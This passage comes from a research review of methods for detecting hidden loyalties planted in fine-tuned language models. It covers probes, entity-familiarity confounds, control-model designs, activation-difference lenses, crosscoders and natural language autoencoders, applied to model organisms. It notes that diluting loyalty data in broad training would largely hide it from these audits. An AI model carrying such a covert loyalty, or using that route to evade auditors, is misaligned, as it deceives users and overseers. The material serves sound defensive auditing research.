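Cross-validation estimates how well a probe works on new data by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. If near-copies of one item end up on both sides of the split, the probe can succeed by recognising them. Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping related items on the same side of the split. In a comparison of two models, both models' activations on a prompt belong in one group, along with their activations on any rewordings and other prompts from the same template.

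Zolfaghari found such a leak in the first version of the fingerprint control. Short or formulaic answers had produced identical or nearly identical activation vectors, and random splitting put some copies in the training set and others in the test set. Zolfaghari then grouped the duplicates, and the corrected AUROC is 0.99 to 1.00. In the honesty experiment, grouping by question lowered the AUROC by at most 0.019. Grouping prompts is necessary, but it can't remove a fingerprint that is present on every prompt. Only holding out whole models can do that, which is impossible with one loyal model and one control because the probe would have no examples of one class to learn from. The LoyalLens code includes grouped cross-validation, which protects against leaks between prompts but not against such a fingerprint.

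Another of Zolfaghari's results may reflect the same problem. The honesty probe worked almost perfectly on questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, in four of the five models, but its AUROC fell to 0.52–0.59 on reworded TruthfulQA questions. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on surface wording, but it would be strange for a direction like that to work on different subjects and fail on paraphrases. Zolfaghari also reports that the adapters in the rewording test may have had a different LoRA configuration, because the original computing environment was lost. If the direction came from the old adapters and the activations from new ones, the probe may have failed because the models had changed.

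A bag-of-words baseline is a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs. Its performance shows how much of a probe's success is possible without access to the model's internals. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained such a baseline on weighted word frequencies, and it did significantly worse than the paper's activation probe at recognising high-stakes conversations.

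When two models read the same prompts, a baseline given just the input can only reach 0.5, because every text occurs once in each class. This holds for LoyalLens but apparently not for Zolfaghari's honesty experiment, where probes on the original models reached between 0.725 and 0.838 before any fine-tuning. Each of these probes used only one model, so its score must come from differences between the correct and incorrect answers. Zolfaghari checked answer length and vocabulary variety, which explained little, but neither check covers which words the answers contain.

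For LoyalLens, counting words in the models' answers is more useful than counting words in their prompts. In Suzuki and colleagues' experiment, word frequencies alone identified the seed 44.5% of the time, nearly as often as the full classifier. Rane predicted the domain slightly better from generated text than from activation summaries (63.9% against 61.1%). 2vane's baselines include asking the model directly, counting how often it mentions the principal, and comparing the probabilities the two models assign to text. A word-count classifier trained on the two models' answers to neutral questions, with the same labels as the probe, would be a fairer comparison. If it also separated the models perfectly, reading the activations would have added nothing to separating them.

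## Is the shift about favouring the entity, or only about knowing it?

If the principal's representation moved in each of several loyal models, in none of several controls, and further than the representations of comparable entities, chance differences between training runs would no longer explain the result. Several things other than loyalty still could. The ink supplier's name appeared more often in the training data for the retailer's model than in the control's, because every recommendation contained it. The recommendations may have taught the model facts about the supplier, such as that it delivers within two days. They may have led the model to associate the name with more positive words without changing which supplier it picks. If the name splits into unusual tokens, the model may only have learned to combine them into one name. The model may also have come to favour small local firms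 in general, which would look specific to this supplier if all the placebos were multinationals.

Even a closely matched control can differ in how often the principal's name appears in its training data. About 120 answer tokens differ between 2vane's loyal training data and the control's. If those tokens spell the principal's name in the loyal data and another name in the control data, the loyal model has had more training in writing the principal's name.

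### Recognising a name

Language models represent how familiar an entity is. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions that encode this familiarity in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, labelled it unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then passed the activation at the last token of each name through a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did.

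Some features separated known from unknown entities in all four categories, and those that did so best were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on "Michael Joordan". The features for unknown entities were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect what the model does. They used 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which the chat version of Gemma 2 2B already declined to answer. When they added the "unknown" direction to the activations at the end of the name and the question, the model declined nearly all of them. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals. They also removed the "unknown" direction d, a unit vector, from every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, replacing W with W − W d dᵀ, and refusals fell sharply.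 For comparison, they steered with ten random features at the same strength. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, which exaggerates the direction's effect, so removing it is better evidence that the model normally relies on it. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

If a model is fine-tuned on a year of chats that mention an obscure supplier, its representation of the supplier would probably move along such a direction, and the model might start answering questions about the supplier that it used to decline. The shift would be specific to the supplier and would affect behaviour, but it would not be favouritism.

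Familiarity also seems to come in degrees, at least in some models. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a preprint under review, uses 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, grouped into ten bands by page views on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented ones. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe at the last token of a question such as "Kim jest …?" ("Who is …?") to distinguish entities in the three most-viewed bands from invented ones. He then computed the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views among the real entities.

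Further training on Polish text raised the correlation in two comparisons. It rose from 0.102 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.277 in its Polish adaptation, PLLuM-12B, and from 0.193 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.359 in its adaptation, PLLuM-8B. Model size mattered less in this sample, since Qwen3 scored only 0.111 at 14 billion parameters. Nobody had set out to make the PLLuM models favour particular Polish athletes, but their activations came to reflect more closely how well known each athlete was.

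Brzezinka attributes the rise to the Polish training alone, though PLLuM's instruction tuning may have contributed. He trained a separate probe for each model, so the higher correlation doesn't show that representations moved along one fixed direction. He also cautions that similar probe results don't establish that two model families share a representation. Steering within one model, Gemma-4-12B, gives more direct evidence. Moving activations along a single familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and moving them the other way cut refusals about unknown entities from 73% to zero.

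More mentions of an entity in the training data can also change behaviour in a way that resembles loyalty. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) counted how often an entity and the answer to a question about it occurred within 50 words of each other in the training data of the Pythia models. The maximum effect of prompt text on the model's answer was smaller when the two occurred together more often. A model trained on many mentions of the ink supplier may therefore not change its answer about the supplier when a customer pastes in a bad review.

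A researcher can estimate how much of a shift is familiarity by building a familiarity direction in the original model from well-known and invented company names, then measuring how much of D lies along it. Ferrando and colleagues found their directions using autoencoders trained on the original Gemma 2, and these directions still worked in the chat version, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves such a direction usable. If nearly all of D lies along the familiarity direction, more frequent mention is enough to explain the shift. If much of D lies elsewhere, facts about the supplier could still explain the rest.

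Translating the prompts won't remove familiarity. Brzezinka replaced the Polish question with an English one and left the names unchanged. Probes trained in one language kept 96–101% of their AUROC in the other when tested on the same entities. On new entities, probes kept 98–100% for the Polish Bielik models but only 74–93% for two Gemma-4 models.

### One entity under several names

Tokenisation matters because researchers often read the activation at the last token of a name. If a supplier's name ends in a common word, such as "Direct", that token has many other uses. A rare name may split into five fragments, and the activation at the fifth depends on how well the model has combined them, which improves with training on the name. The suspect and control models receive identical tokens at test time, so the tokens themselves can't cause a difference between their activations, but a difference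 in how well each model has learned to combine them can. Using a control trained on the name equally often removes most of this effect.

Placebo names should also have about as many tokens as the target's name. Brzezinka chose invented names so that token count alone distinguished them from real entities with an AUROC of only 0.50–0.57 in each category. But names with the same number of tokens can still differ in how common those tokens are.

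A stronger test is to vary the name, since many entities have more than one. If the retailer's model favours the supplier, the shift should appear with the supplier's brand name, its registered name and perhaps its initials. If the model has only learned a string of tokens, the shift should appear only with that string. The test works only if the model links the names to the same entity.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, distinguish entities. They gave each model a sentence twice and took the activation at the last token of the second mention, so that the activation could reflect words that came after the name. They scored each entity on whether its mentions lay close together with few other entities' mentions among them. A score of 1 means perfect separation. At each model's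 best layer, the score summarised over names of increasing difficulty was about 0.8–0.9 for names that several entities share, and 0.66–0.8 for entities with several names.

Both results depend heavily on the layer. In Llama 2 7B, the figure for shared names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8, where the activations for Georgia the country and Georgia the American state were clearly separated. For entities with several names, it rose from 0.30 to 0.81, then fell in later layers. The model scored only 0.5 when an entity's names had little spelling in common, as with the basketball club Saski Baskonia, which also went by "Taugrés". Failing to find the shift under a second name is therefore weak evidence against favouritism, unless the control model links the two names.

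These scores may overstate how well the models separate the entities. Sakata and colleagues reduced the activations to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate the labelled entities. They didn't apply this step to their random baseline, so we can't tell how much separation it would produce from noise. They did apply it to a second baseline, FastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. FastText scored lower than the models, so context seems to help.

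The reverse test uses a name that the entity shares with something else. If the supplier is called Phoenix, the researcher can measure the shift on sentences about the supplier and on sentences about the city in Arizona. A shift of equal size in both would be a response to the word itself, or would come from early layers where the two meanings aren't yet represented differently.

### Favouring a whole category

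The less selective 7B model that Lamerton and Roger trained for comparison shows what loyalty to a category might look like. The training data for their main models included conversations in which the model refuses to help extremist supporters of politicians similar to the principal, A. The comparison model learned only from the loyal conversations. The table shows how often the judge found the loyal behaviour in the comparison model.

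| Conversation | Loyal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Extreme user who supports A | 77% of 200 |
| Extreme user who opposes A | 39% of 100 |
| Extreme user who supports another politician | 19% of 100 |
| User without extreme views | 5% of 100 |

The rate for other politicians ranged from 9 in 17 conversations for one to 0 in 11 for another. Lamerton and Roger report that politicians who resemble A had the highest rates, and conclude that the model had learned loyalty to a category. The evidence for this is thin, because nearly half of the 19 cases concern a single politician, and the rate for the other seven together is 12%. Lamerton and Roger also checked ten of the judge's positive verdicts on other politicians by hand and found three wrong, so the true total may be closer to 13.

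The 39% is harder to reconcile with loyalty of any kind, because these users wanted to act against A. Lamerton and Roger suggest that the model learned to respond to extreme content about A, whether or not it would benefit A. Such a model could show a large and specific shift in A's representation without consistently serving A's interests. A researcher who tests only prompts that favour the principal would miss this.

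The variation between politicians matters most for placebos. The difference between A and the placebo would be 24 percentage points if the only placebo were the politician with 9 in 17, and 77 if it were the politician who had none. Representations need not follow the same pattern as these behavioural rates, but an average over placebos could hide an equally wide range. Ranking the placebos beforehand by how closely they resemble the target in the original model, and reporting the shift for each, gives more detail than comparing one close set with one distant set. If the loyalty is to the target alone, the shift should be large for the target and small even for its closest neighbours, whereas if it is to the category, the shift should decline gradually with distance.

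The main models have the opposite problem, because they were trained to refuse extremist supporters of similar politicians, which made some of those politicians targets too. If this training moved those politicians' representations away from A's, D would include that movement in A's shift. Placebos should therefore include close neighbours that the training data probably didn't mention, although an auditor without the data can only guess which those are.

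### Liking an entity and acting for it

Valence is how favourable or unfavourable an association is. A model may describe the ink supplier warmly and never recommend it when a rival is cheaper. It may also recommend the supplier out of a fixed preference, without regard to whether the supplier gains much or little. 2vane's Principal Exchange Rate is meant to distinguish a fixed preference from one that depends on what the principal stands to gain. It fits a straight-line formula to the model's choices between two options:

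y = α + β·m + γ·c

Here y appears to be the log-probability of the option that favours the principal minus that of the other option. 2vane calls α the valence and β the sensitivity to the stakes. In the illustration below, m is the supplier's gain from a sale, in thousands of pounds, and c is the amount the customer would overpay, in tens of pounds. On this reading, γ measures how strongly the customer's cost counts against the supplier.

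One invented model has a fixed preference, with α = 1.2, β = 0 and γ = −0.5. A second invented model responds to the stakes, with α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and γ = −0.5. The percentages are the chance of choosing the supplier, 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), if the model must pick one of the two options.

| Supplier's gain (m) | Customer's cost (c) | Fixed preference | Responds to the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | y = 1.2 (77%) | y = 0.2 (55%) |
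| 2 | 0 | y = 1.2 (77%) | y = 1.2 (77%) |
| 6 | 0 | y = 1.2 (77%) | y = 3.2 (96%) |
| 6 | 4 | y = −0.8 (31%) | y = 1.2 (77%) |

At a gain of £2,000 the models behave identically, so a single kind of question can't distinguish them. When the gain rises to £6,000 and the customer would overpay by £40, the first model usually protects the customer and the second still picks the supplier. The second model trades £10 of the customer's money for each £1,000 the supplier gains, and the measure is presumably named after this kind of trade-off.

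The value of α depends on what counts as m = 0. If the researcher measured m from a typical gain of £2,000 instead of from no gain, the second model's α would be 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2, the same as the first's. A positive β may not be specific to the principal, since a helpful model might give weight to large gains for any company. 2vane compares the loyal model with the control by difference-in-differences, which can remove a tendency that both share.

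2vane reports "valence-not-reason" for its loyal models in both model families, meaning that they favoured the principal by an amount that didn't depend on the stakes. The project's summary gives no coefficients, so it's hard to judge how close β was to zero or how precisely 2vane measured it. A near-zero β could come from the training, if the loyal answers favoured the principal whatever was at stake, or the models could be too small to process the stakes at all. Testing whether the same models respond when the stakes concern the user would help distinguish these explanations.

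The result limits what LoyalLens can claim. Kwon and colleagues proposed looking for an entity with special action-guiding status, but by 2vane's own measure the principal is not a reason for these models to act. The probe that distinguished the models from their controls so well was therefore not detecting loyalty in that stronger sense. A fixed preference is still a bias, though, and the retailer's customers would want to know that the first model in the table picks the supplier 77% of the time when the options are otherwise equal.

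The Principal Exchange Rate measures a model's decisions rather than its representation geometry. It requires the probabilities of the two answers but no activations, so researchers could measure it without access to the weights if a provider disclosed those probabilities. It can show that a preference exists and what affects it, but not whether a shift in the residual stream is related to that preference.

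### Controls that separate the explanations

Separating these explanations takes several controls that all learn about the same entity. For the ink supplier, the researcher would fine-tune four copies of the original model on the retailer's chats, with the recommendations replaced by:

- neutral mentions, such as "the order from this supplier arrived";
- facts about its address, products and delivery times;
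- praise that contains no new facts and recommends nothing;
- criticism with the same restrictions.

The name must appear equally often, and in similar sentences, in all four and in the suspect's data. The proportion of mentions in the model's answers rather than in customers' messages should also match, because many developers train only on the answers.

To see what each explanation predicts, let f be the shift from seeing the name, including any improvement in combining its tokens. Let k be the shift from learning the facts, v the shift from praise (−v from criticism), and τ the shift from learning to favour the supplier. Each is a vector with the placebos' average shift already subtracted. If these shifts add, the neutral control moves by f, the factual one by f + k, the praising one by f + v and the critical one by f − v. The table gives the suspect's shift minus each control's.

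| Explanation for the suspect's shift | Minus neutral | Minus factual | Minus praising | Minus critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency or tokenisation (f) | 0 | −k | −v | v |
| Facts (f + k) | k | 0 | k − v | k + v |
| Warmer associations (f + v) | v | v − k | 0 | 2v |
| Favouring (f + τ) | τ | τ − k | τ − v | τ + v |

In the first three rows, one control matches the suspect, and that match identifies the explanation. In the last row, none matches, unless favouring moves the representation in the same way as facts or praise. But a suspect that has learned both facts and praise, f + k + v, also differs from all four controls. A fifth control, trained on factual praise at the same frequency, can rule that out. If the suspect still differs from it, and the difference recurs with new seeds, then frequency, facts and warmth don't explain the shift. If the control trained on criticism moves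 the representation in the same direction as the one trained on praise, that movement reflects opinionated language and not approval.

These controls all concern the same supplier, so none of them tests for a category. To test for one, the researcher needs to measure the ranked placebos in every model.

Praise alone might also teach a model to recommend the supplier, so the researcher should give all six models the same purchasing decisions, with varied stakes. If the praising model recommends the supplier as often as the suspect does, it has learned the behaviour being tested and can't serve as a control. If it praises the supplier but buys from whoever is cheapest, any remaining difference between it and the suspect is a good candidate for the part of the representation that affects the choice. With three seeds per model, the design needs 18 adapters, half as many as Rane trained.

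## Can the entity be found when nobody has named it?

The measurements described so far all require the name of a suspected entity. The placebo suppliers, the sentence templates and the control models that learned only facts or praise depend on somebody already suspecting the ink supplier. But an auditor may have only the fine-tuned model and its base model, and no particular entity to suspect.

An auditor can test a list of candidates, but long lists produce false alarms, and a list can't reveal a principal who isn't on it. In Lamerton and Roger's comparison between politicians, the principal's detection rate was 18%, measured on only 50 completions (95% confidence interval 9.8–30.8%). If an auditor ran the same test on 49 innocent politicians, each with a true rate of 6%, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one of them scored 18% or more.

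The alternative is to start from the activation difference and translate it into words. This difference includes all of the drift from the base model, so most of the words for the retailer's model would presumably concern apologies and order numbers, and the supplier would appear only if its share of the difference were large enough to stand out.

### Reading the average difference as words

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), the method introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, has four steps.

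1. Run both models on unrelated web text and average the activation differences at each of the first five token positions. This gives five vectors that reflect what fine-tuning added regardless of the text.
2. Translate each vector δ̄ into vocabulary tokens. The logit lens treats δ̄ as if it had just left the last layer and gives token t the score uₜ · norm(δ̄), where uₜ is the vector the model uses to score t as the next token and norm is its final rescaling step. Patchscope lets a model do the translation. The researchers write a prompt in which each token is repeated after an arrow, put a multiple of δ̄ in place of the last activation, and record which token the model predicts. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to produce the word that the vector resembles.
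3. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ̄ at every token position while it answers 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The multiple is the largest that leaves the text coherent.
4. Give the token lists, plus one steered and one unsteered answer to each request, to an auditing agent built on GPT-5. The agent can put a limited number of questions to both models and then describes what the fine-tuning was for. A second language model, which knows the truth, grades the description from 1 to 5.

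The researchers tried this on 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the organisms had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had learned from harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Six had learned to play Taboo, a guessing game in which they give hints about a secret word without saying it, and one had learned to love cats. For comparison, black-box agents received only the unsteered answers and a number of questions.

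| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large, but for a false-fact organism, a grade of 2 only requires the agent to name the core topic, such as cake baking. Higher grades require particular false claims. The 91% therefore mainly measures how often the agent found the topic. An equally good result for the retailer's model would be a description such as "customer service for office equipment". Some of the false facts do concern an entity. One group of organisms, for example, was trained on the false claim that voters in Kansas approved an amendment on abortion. An agent that named Kansas would have found an entity, but one that the model has learned something about and doesn't favour.

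The cat-loving model, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, is the only organism of the 33 with a learned preference. Its ten most likely Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without asking any questions. This result is informative because the model learned the preference from lists of numbers. The word "cat" didn't appear in the training data, so neither the frequency of the word nor new facts about cats can explain why it appeared in the difference, and ADL found a preference rather than only a topic. But this is one model, and cats are a kind of animal, not a particular entity. The researchers chose it because no other openly available model reliably showed the preference it was trained to have. A model trained in the same way to love something else would have been a useful control, since a Patchscope prompt might bring up common animals for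 other reasons.

### Mixed training data largely removes the trace

Surprisingly, the opening words of a random web page can reveal a model's training topic, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can reduce its training error by representing cake all the time, even at the start of a news article.

A rough calculation shows why unrelated training data would prevent this. Let b be the strength with which the model represents the topic on every text. Suppose this improves its predictions by g·b on each document about the topic and worsens them by ½c·b² on each unrelated document, and that a fraction q of the documents are about the topic. The average benefit is

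q g b − ½(1 − q) c b²

which is greatest at

b = (q / (1 − q)) · (g / c)

The strength b is proportional to the ratio of topic documents to unrelated ones. If all the documents are about the topic, q is 1 and nothing in the data limits b. One unrelated document for every ten topic documents limits b to 10g/c, and equal numbers limit it to g/c. When unrelated documents are included, the model can still learn the topic, but training favours representing it only where it is relevant.

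The experiments support this. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding only 4,000 web documents made the readable traces much weaker, and in Llama 3.2 1B it reduced them to the baseline level. With equal numbers of both kinds of document, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. With two web documents for each one about the false fact, steered text was barely closer to the training documents than unsteered text, although some relevant tokens still appeared in Qwen3 1.7B. Adding web text also weakened the false beliefs, considerably in Llama and much less in the other two models.

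A loyalty can survive much heavier dilution, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's models when only one conversation in 32 was a loyalty conversation. ADL had already stopped working at a ratio of 1 to 1, and by the formula above, a ratio of 1 to 31 leaves a constant trace about 3% as strong. Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods on these models, so the real size of the trace is unknown, but there is little reason to expect the first few tokens of a web page to reveal the politician. The ink supplier would be a similar case if staff recommended it in one chat out of thirty.

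These results also raise doubts about narrowly trained organisms as test cases. The researchers found little or no readable trace when they applied ADL to models that had gone through broad fine-tuning, such as the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant. A detection method that succeeds on an organism trained on a single topic may be exploiting an artefact of that training. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the organism keeps its intended behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the finding in *AuditBench*, where they used several training methods so that their results would depend less on any one of them.

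Narrow training is still realistic for some attackers. For five false-fact organisms on two models, the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model, which had no chat training. The difference therefore included everything the model had learned in becoming an assistant, but the agent's grades were not significantly lower. Someone who adds a loyalty to a finished chat model in a short, narrow training run would probably leave a trace that ADL could detect, but an insider who can mix the same examples into the main training data would not.

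*Diff Mining* (2026) argues that ADL needs a very salient signal, and compares the two models' scores for the next token instead of their activations. It can therefore use differences among tokens that neither model is likely to produce. For example, a loyal model may consistently give its principal's name a slightly higher score than the base model does, even where the name has almost no chance of appearing in the answer.

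### One dictionary for two models

An average over unrelated texts keeps only what is constant, whereas a loyalty may show up on a small fraction of texts. Crosscoders can in principle find such changes. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary from two models at once. Its encoder reads both models' activations on the same text and produces a single list of feature values zⱼ, most of them zero. Its decoder has two vectors for each feature and uses them to rebuild both activations:

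ĥ_base = Σ zⱼ dⱼ_base
ĥ_ft = Σ zⱼ dⱼ_ft

(Each sum also has a constant term, omitted here.) If a feature matters only in the fine-tuned model, its base vector should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore rank features by

Rⱼ = ‖dⱼ_ft‖ / (‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_ft‖)

which is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and 1 for a feature that appears only in the fine-tuned model. An auditor starts with the highest scores, reads the texts on which each of those features is most active, and steers with it to see what it does. None of this requires a suspect.

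A high score can be misleading, though. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two artefacts of the original training objective. This objective penalises each feature by its value times the combined length of its two vectors, to keep the list of features sparse.

An artefact called complete shrinkage can make a feature look new even though the base model has it too. Suppose a feature's vector should have length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model. On a text where the feature's value is 1, training picks the length b that minimises (s − b)² + λb, where s is the correct length and λ is the strength of the penalty. This gives b = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the lengths become 0.8 and 0, so R is 1, as it would be for a new feature.

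The other artefact is latent decoupling. If both models represent printer ink, the crosscoder can store it as one feature with two vectors, or as two features that are active on the same texts, one with a vector for the base model and one with a vector for the fine-tuned model. The penalty adds up the same lengths in both cases, so training doesn't favour the single feature. If the crosscoder uses two, the fine-tuned model's feature looks as if it was learned in fine-tuning.

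To measure how common these artefacts are, Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. For each feature that seemed to exist only in the chat model, they calculated how much its vector had to be scaled to fit each model's activations, then divided the base model's scaling factor by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. The original objective produced 3,176 apparently new features, most of which failed this test. A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features per batch and does not penalise vector length, largely avoided the artefacts. Its scores also predicted which features mattered. Adding the higher-scoring half of its top 3,176 features to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output over the first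 few tokens of a response, while adding the lower-scoring half closed 6%.

Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an existing concept that has become active in new circumstances, and BatchTopK does not solve this problem. It is especially relevant to loyalties, because a model that becomes loyal to a well-known politician already had a representation of him. Fine-tuning changes when the model uses that representation and what it does with it. The crosscoder has a single value for each feature and text, shared by both models, so it cannot directly record that the fine-tuned model represents the politician in a conversation where the base model would not.

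Crosscoders also tend to overlook small changes, because a shift that affects few texts contributes little to the total reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* deals with this by reserving 80% of the dictionary for features that the models don't share and adding a term to the training objective:

L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ zⱼ (dⱼ_ft − dⱼ_base)‖²

The sum includes only the reserved features, so they alone have to account for the activation difference. To make this difference larger, part of the training text consists of general prompts with answers written by one of the two models, and both models process the same prompt and answer. The crosscoder is therefore trained on examples of how the fine-tuned model answers, without anyone having to guess what is unusual about it.

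The preprint tests this on ten organisms with up to 9 billion parameters: six trained on harmful advice, two on false facts, one Taboo model and the cat lover. For each organism, the researchers examined the three features with the highest scores and counted a success if steering and the most strongly activating texts matched the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. The best rival, a crosscoder with designated shared features, succeeded on six. (For one of the ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, the preprint lists five successes in one place and counts four in another.)

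The researchers knew what each organism had learned when they judged the features, so ten out of ten was easier for them to reach than it would be for an auditor. They also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text where they had it, though they report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively. In a comparison closer to a real audit, a language model was given no information about the training and had to infer its purpose from five activating texts and a pair of steered answers. With Delta-Crosscoder, its grades were about as high as ADL's best on harmful advice, false facts and Taboo, but lower on the cat lover, the only organism with a preference. Steering with the relevant feature made the base model talk about dogs and dolphins as well as cats, so the feature seems to represent animals in general rather than cats specifically.

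The preprint's null test was also easy, because it compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the reserved features scored between 0.492 and 0.506, as expected for identical models. An auditor needs to know what happens with two harmless fine-tunes, which do differ. Some features would presumably score high even then, and the auditor would have to decide whether a feature for polite apologies or one for a brand of printer ink deserved attention.

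*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) comes closest to naming a favoured party, though it compares unrelated models. It builds a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model, and applies it to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The features exclusive to Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature in the other model had almost no effect.

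Jiralerspong and Bricken also steered with these features on prompts about other countries, and the models still began to talk about the Communist Party or American superiority. They conclude that the features concern a specific country rather than propaganda or exceptionalism in general. This is good evidence of what the features are about, but it doesn't establish that the special treatment is limited to that country. One could test this by suppressing the Qwen feature and asking about embarrassing episodes in other countries' histories. If those answers also became franker, the feature would at least partly control censorship in general.

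Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, so their search was not entirely blind. However, a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds surprised them. The results also depend on chance, since the Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs of the crosscoder but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only four. Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening, followed by separate tests. If a feature pointed to the ink supplier, a follow-up test could compute the difference-in-differences with rival suppliers on prompts not used in the search. The method worked poorly in preliminary comparisons between a base model and its fine-tune, the comparison that matters for the retailer.

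### Descriptions in sentences

ADL and crosscoders produce tokens and example texts that somebody still has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces sentences. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a short description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains both with the reward

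r = −2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and −4 for a vector in the opposite direction. Nobody has to label any activations. On the other hand, the reward doesn't require the description to be true, only that the reconstructor can recover the vector from it.

The NLAs that other researchers had released were each trained on a single model's activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* examines whether they can also describe the difference between two models. As a preliminary test, the researchers combined activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mentioned the expected word, here "queen", in 80–87% of cases and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted one, so the verbaliser can handle subtraction, at least for simple analogies. An NLA built for the original model also worked on lightly fine-tuned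 versions of it, but was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, whose developers had continued training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code.

The main test covered four original models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had 20 fine-tuned Taboo versions, and each version hid a different word. The prompts were neutral and never mentioned the hidden word. The most informative token positions came before the user's message, among the formatting markers and the standard instruction that the model is a helpful assistant. An auditor could therefore look for the word without designing prompts or having the fine-tuned model write anything. However, the activations at these positions are the same whatever the user asks, so running 20 prompts still gives only one vector per position for each model.

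A description may contain the right word by accident, so the cross-organism control described earlier also counts mentions of the other models' secret words. Mᵢⱼ is the percentage of descriptions of model i that mention word j, so the entries Mᵢᵢ are correct mentions and all the others are false positives. The word "book" failed this check most clearly. It would have looked like one of the method's best results without the control, but it also appeared in 40% of the Qwen2.5-7B NLA's descriptions of models hiding something else.

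An auditor who doesn't know the word can use the same table by looking along the suspect's row and subtracting from each entry the average for that word in the other models:

Eᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ − mean over other models k of Mₖⱼ

Suppose "book" appears in 45% of the suspect model's descriptions and "cloud" in 30%, while the averages for other models are 40% and 1%. "Cloud" is the better candidate, although it appears less often, because it is 29 points above the other models' average and "book" is only 5 points above. The other models are controls, so they should be fine-tunes of the same original model, read with the same NLA at the same positions.

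Further training made the NLA better at this task. The researchers rewarded it for naming the secret words of six Taboo models, mixed in word analogies to preserve its general ability, and tested it on seven models whose words were not used in training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that mentioned the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Mentions of the other models' words mostly stayed below 2%, so the NLA had not just learned to list common nouns, though it mentioned "snow" in up to 12.6% of descriptions for models with a different secret word. The words "flag" and "flame" remained hard to recover. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and words that the original NLA never found were still missing. The prompts in this experiment were direct requests for the secret word, so whoever wrote them had to know that there was one.

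The NLA was less successful with broader training objectives. On three Qwen models trained on harmful advice, an auditing agent with NLA descriptions scored an average of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for ADL and 1.80 for a black-box agent. The descriptions usually began with a text's genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned finance or medicine only in passing. The agent mistook the recurring genre and format for the finding.

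The NLA has therefore been shown to name a hidden word, but not a favoured entity. A Taboo model's secret word is the subject of every conversation it was trained on, but the model doesn't favour it. If an NLA described the retailer's model and mentioned the ink supplier, the auditor would have a name to investigate but would not know whether the model recommends the supplier, warns against it or was merely trained on a lot of text about it. ShayanShamsi's Coca-Cola and Pepsi models would be a harder test for all of these methods. If both training sets mention both brands, a method that only detects the topic should produce both names for both models, while one that detects the preference should also identify which brand each model favours.

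## What can be done without a matched control model?

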